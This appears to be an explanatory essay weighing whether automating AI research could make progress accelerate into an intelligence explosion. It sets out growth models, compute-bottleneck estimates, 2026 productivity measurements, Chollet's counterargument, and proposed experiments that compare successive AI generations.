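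John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a milder view in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. He thinks a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. But in his view, attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones, including Andrej Karpathy's, have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies that the companies are now much closer to such leaps. He cites Anthropic's rising automation figures, but AI can do a larger share of the work without producing such leaps.

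Thickstun's description matches the published record well. Anthropic's best answer is that leaps may not be necessary, since ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains they could explain to a single change of architecture. If they are right, automating all the work between leaps would still leave out the rare ideas that have mattered most. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the judgment needed to find those ideas.

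## Whether each generation speeds up the next

Even if an AI system did all the work of building a better successor, progress might not speed up. One system might take a year to build its successor, and that successor, though better, might take two years to build the next. Progress speeds up only if research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that people often conflate. AI research is automatable once AI can match human researchers' improvements at the same cost. An acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without extra people, chips or other inputs from outside. An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, would take capabilities to infinity in a finite time. Good's 1965 argument went directly from automation to an explosion,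 but Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may never come if ideas get harder to find or a scarce input limits progress.

### A simple model of acceleration

Most of the debate uses a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the whole economy. Applied to AI, it tracks software quality, A. If A doubles, developers need half as much compute to train a model of the same ability. The growth rate of A, written g, follows

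g ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, quadrupling A halves the growth rate.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

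g ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Over ten doublings, A grows 1,024-fold. If λ − β is 0.1, the growth rate doubles (1,024^0.1 = 2) and the doubling time halves. If λ − β is −0.2, the growth rate falls to a quarter and the doubling time quadruples. The table starts from a doubling time of six months, roughly the estimate for language-model software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025).

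| Doublings of A so far | Doubling time if λ − β = 0.1 | If λ − β = 0 | If λ − β = −0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 43 months | 60 months | 130 months |

With λ − β at 0.1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about seven years. This is hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions usually bend such a curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity. One such friction in software is that a program's efficiency has an upper limit.

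Replacing human researchers with AI could also bring a single large jump in speed. Eth and Davidson argue that, soon after AI can do all of this research, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If that made progress ten times as fast, the doubling time in the slowing case would start at about 18 days and lengthen to 73 days. The ten doublings would make software a thousand times as efficient in 13 months, so progress could be fast even while it was slowing down.

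### When computing power stays fixed

So far the model assumes that more AI researchers always mean proportionally more research effort. But researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes compute. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute K and researchers L have equal weights and σ is 0.5, effective effort is

1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

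When both inputs are 1, effort is 1. If compute stays at 1, ten times as many researchers raise effort to 1.8, and an unlimited number raise it to 2 at most, because the term 0.5/K stays at 0.5. The table compares this case with two higher elasticities. Its last row applies the conditions for explosive growth derived in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025).

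| AI researchers, with compute fixed at 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Growth becomes explosive if | β is negative | λ/2 is larger than β | λ is larger than β |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI. In practice, a σ below 1 therefore rules out an explosion on fixed hardware.

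When σ is 1, the result depends on the weight of research labor relative to other inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this version to technology in general and gives cognitive labor a weight of 0.7, because labor accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in the United States. AI laboratories spend a much larger share on compute, so labor's weight there is probably lower.

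Progress can also stall when AI is good at improving only some parts of the software. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one step to almost nothing, training becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on that step gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary burst of progress a growth spurt. They also point out that some parts are already near a ceiling, since a routine that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes many.

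Other improvements help only on larger computers, as the transformer's growing advantage over older networks suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training compute. If T is 10, increasing A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but increasing A to 1,000 adds nothing further. They also offer a more optimistic explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large computers because they expected larger computers every year, and they might look for different ones if hardware stayed fixed.

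Hardware won't stay fixed in practice. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish a software loop from loops in which AI designs better chips or helps produce more of them. There is also an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect these wider loops to be slower, and they may run into shortages of power or capital.

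If the stock of chips stopped growing, the software loop would have to improve algorithms 2.2 times as fast to keep up the earlier pace of growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year brings 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, 2.5 times as much investment in hardware and a threefold gain from better algorithms, or about 11-fold growth in total. Without more chips, only the threefold gain would remain.

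### Estimates that fall on both sides of the threshold

If A has grown at a steady rate, the model makes it possible to estimate λ/β without knowing either number separately. The growth rate g stays constant only if rising effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of ideas, so

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

For example, if A doubles every six months while research effort doubles every year, the ratio is 2, above the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so AI doing the research could overcome diminishing returns.

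Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio of growth in software efficiency to growth in research effort. When they measured effort by counting published papers, their central estimates for computer vision, game-playing and language models were all above 1, but very uncertain. They then used figures for OpenAI, where compute spending had been growing about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency tripled each year. If compute is given two-thirds of the weight in measuring effort, the ratio is about 0.96.

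Those figures describe a period when compute and staff both grew. If only the number of AI researchers grows and σ is 1, the ratio falls to about 0.32 because researchers have a weight of one-third. A thousand times as many researchers would then produce only ten times as much effort. The same adjustment brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, including those based on papers. The case for an explosion depends more on whether researchers can replace compute than on the historical ratio.

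Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this directly, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A firm that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using much more compute per person. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would allow a software explosion.

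They then counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. These experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries, because the largest models grew faster than compute prices fell. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would be useless without also adding large experiments.

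Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much for research as for training. The size of this fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the decade. When they calculated compute prices differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, although they describe all their checks as giving similar results.

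Which version is right depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Eth and Davidson think better algorithms would let experiments use less compute and so loosen the limit. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this doesn't help if developers use the same efficiency gains to build more capable frontier models, because a full-size test still takes the same share of their chips. AI researchers could get around this by learning to draw better conclusions from small tests. Published small trials of new architectures have predicted large-scale results poorly, which favors the pessimistic version for now.

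*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also accounts for the initial jump in speed, the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns from researchers working in parallel. It doesn't independently support Eth and Davidson's estimate, because both draw heavily on the same earlier study. A reader on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to an important estimate in the paper were guesses by five laboratory employees. A precise model can't make such guesses more reliable, but it does show which ones affect the result most.

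*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software improvements that let more copies of an AI researcher run from those that let AI do tasks that previously required people. Suppose a project takes ten hours, one of which requires people. However many AI copies help, the project can get at most ten times faster. If better AI takes over half of the human hour, the limit rises to twenty times. But the paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't settle the dispute about σ.

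Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates of substitution inconclusive. They suggest measuring how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort, instead of working out exactly how people, AI and compute combine.

### What the measurements show in 2026

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1

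They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5 from the historical link between ECI scores and compute. The middle quantity must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

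Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers in early 2025 were not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than tenfold gain over the same interval. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

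This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. In one estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But the fourfold figure is probably much too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and even a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only one part of research.

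An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and again over the last five, the recent gain would be about 14% per point, close to the original threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the company finds AI much more useful than before. But it also means research inputs are growing faster, so the estimated return to research will fall unless algorithms improve faster too.

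Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026, finds no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This is evidence against a rapid takeoff inside the company, but a slower, self-sustaining acceleration could continue for years before it doubled the pace of progress. With λ − β at 0.1, doubling takes 43 months.

In a September 2026 article, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the author Ramez Naam also looked for acceleration in the laboratories' own charts. He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. AI could still speed up research without getting better at each task, because a laboratory can run more agents on the tasks they already do well. The gain would be limited, though, since running more agents uses more compute and doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do.

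None of these measurements shows whether general intelligence would accelerate along with software. An AI might get better at optimizing training code, which a program can score, without learning to run a business or treat patients. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. That narrow acceleration could still spread to other abilities if the system discovered, for example, a way for models to learn new subjects from very little data.

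### Chollet's argument from science

François Chollet, who proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He thinks a designer can't increase intelligence in isolation, because what a mind can do depends on its body, surroundings and culture. People solve hard problems with language, tools and knowledge inherited from earlier generations. No individual has designed a mind better than their own, and Chollet argues that if this ever happens, it will be the work of civilization as a whole. He expects that a more intelligent AI would soon be limited by factors outside itself.

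Chollet's main evidence is science, which in a sense already improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments and faster computers, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists and the resources they use have grown exponentially, yet he judges that progress has been roughly linear. Easy discoveries come first, and larger communities spend more effort on coordination. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern.

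Steady progress from exponentially growing effort doesn't show what would happen if progress itself supplied the effort. In the growth model, if effort doubles every two years, A doubles every year when λ/β is 2 and every four years when λ/β is 0.5. Both look like straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but if AI did the research, the first would accelerate and the second would slow down. The history of science doesn't test this, because discoveries in physics don't produce more physicists, who each take more than two decades to train. Scientists' brains have also stayed the same. AI research can change the AI doing the research, and more efficient software can let more copies of it run the same day.

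This answer shows that Chollet's evidence doesn't rule out an explosion, but doesn't refute his point about limits outside the mind. If chips and experiments limit AI research as strongly as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies, he is right about software on fixed hardware, whatever the value of λ/β. His argument, like the dispute among economists, therefore depends on how strong those limits are.

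### Giving two generations the same budget

A direct experiment would need fewer assumptions. Researchers could take an older AI system and its successor, give both the same starting model, chips, money and time, and let each build the best new model it can. An independent test would then compare the two new models. Because training results vary by chance, each system would need many attempts.

Having both systems improve the same model shows whether the newer one is a better researcher, but not whether the chain accelerates. In a real chain, the newer system has to improve on a better model, where ideas may be harder to find. A second comparison would therefore have each system try to improve on itself. Suppose the older system makes its software 10% more efficient in a month. If its successor gains 12% in a month on the same budget, progress is accelerating. If it gains 8%, it may still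 be the better researcher, but the difficulty of the problems has grown faster than its skill.

Experiments with coding agents come closest to testing this. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored higher when improved agents edited the code than when the first agent did all the editing, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the recursion matters. But the two versions had unequal budgets. Li and colleagues also published MetaAI-Mini, a smaller protocol for repeating this kind of experiment on short programming problems, but without a completed run.

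The hyperagents experiment was fairer because it took the part that makes improvements from an early agent and a later one, and gave both parts the same number of attempts at a new task. The later one did better, but neither could change itself during the test, so the experiment covered only one step in a series of improvements.

In robotics, Luo and colleagues found studies in which robots improved their behavior, learned later tasks more easily or improved their own learning procedures. None of the studies they reviewed isolated a gain that came from recursion. They propose a two-round experiment to isolate such a gain, with controls and an estimate of the hardware cost. A fair comparison is harder in physical tests because grippers wear out and objects get damaged between rounds, and restoring the original software doesn't repair them.

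Frontier laboratories already run part of the test when they give successive models the same research task, as Anthropic does with its exercise in speeding up training code. But that exercise produces a faster program for training a small model, and the small model can't do the next round of research. Coding agents avoid this problem because each new agent costs little to make and can immediately edit the next one, though the language model inside them stays the same. A test that also replaced the language model would need successors that can do research themselves, and producing them currently requires very large, expensive training runs on both sides of the comparison.
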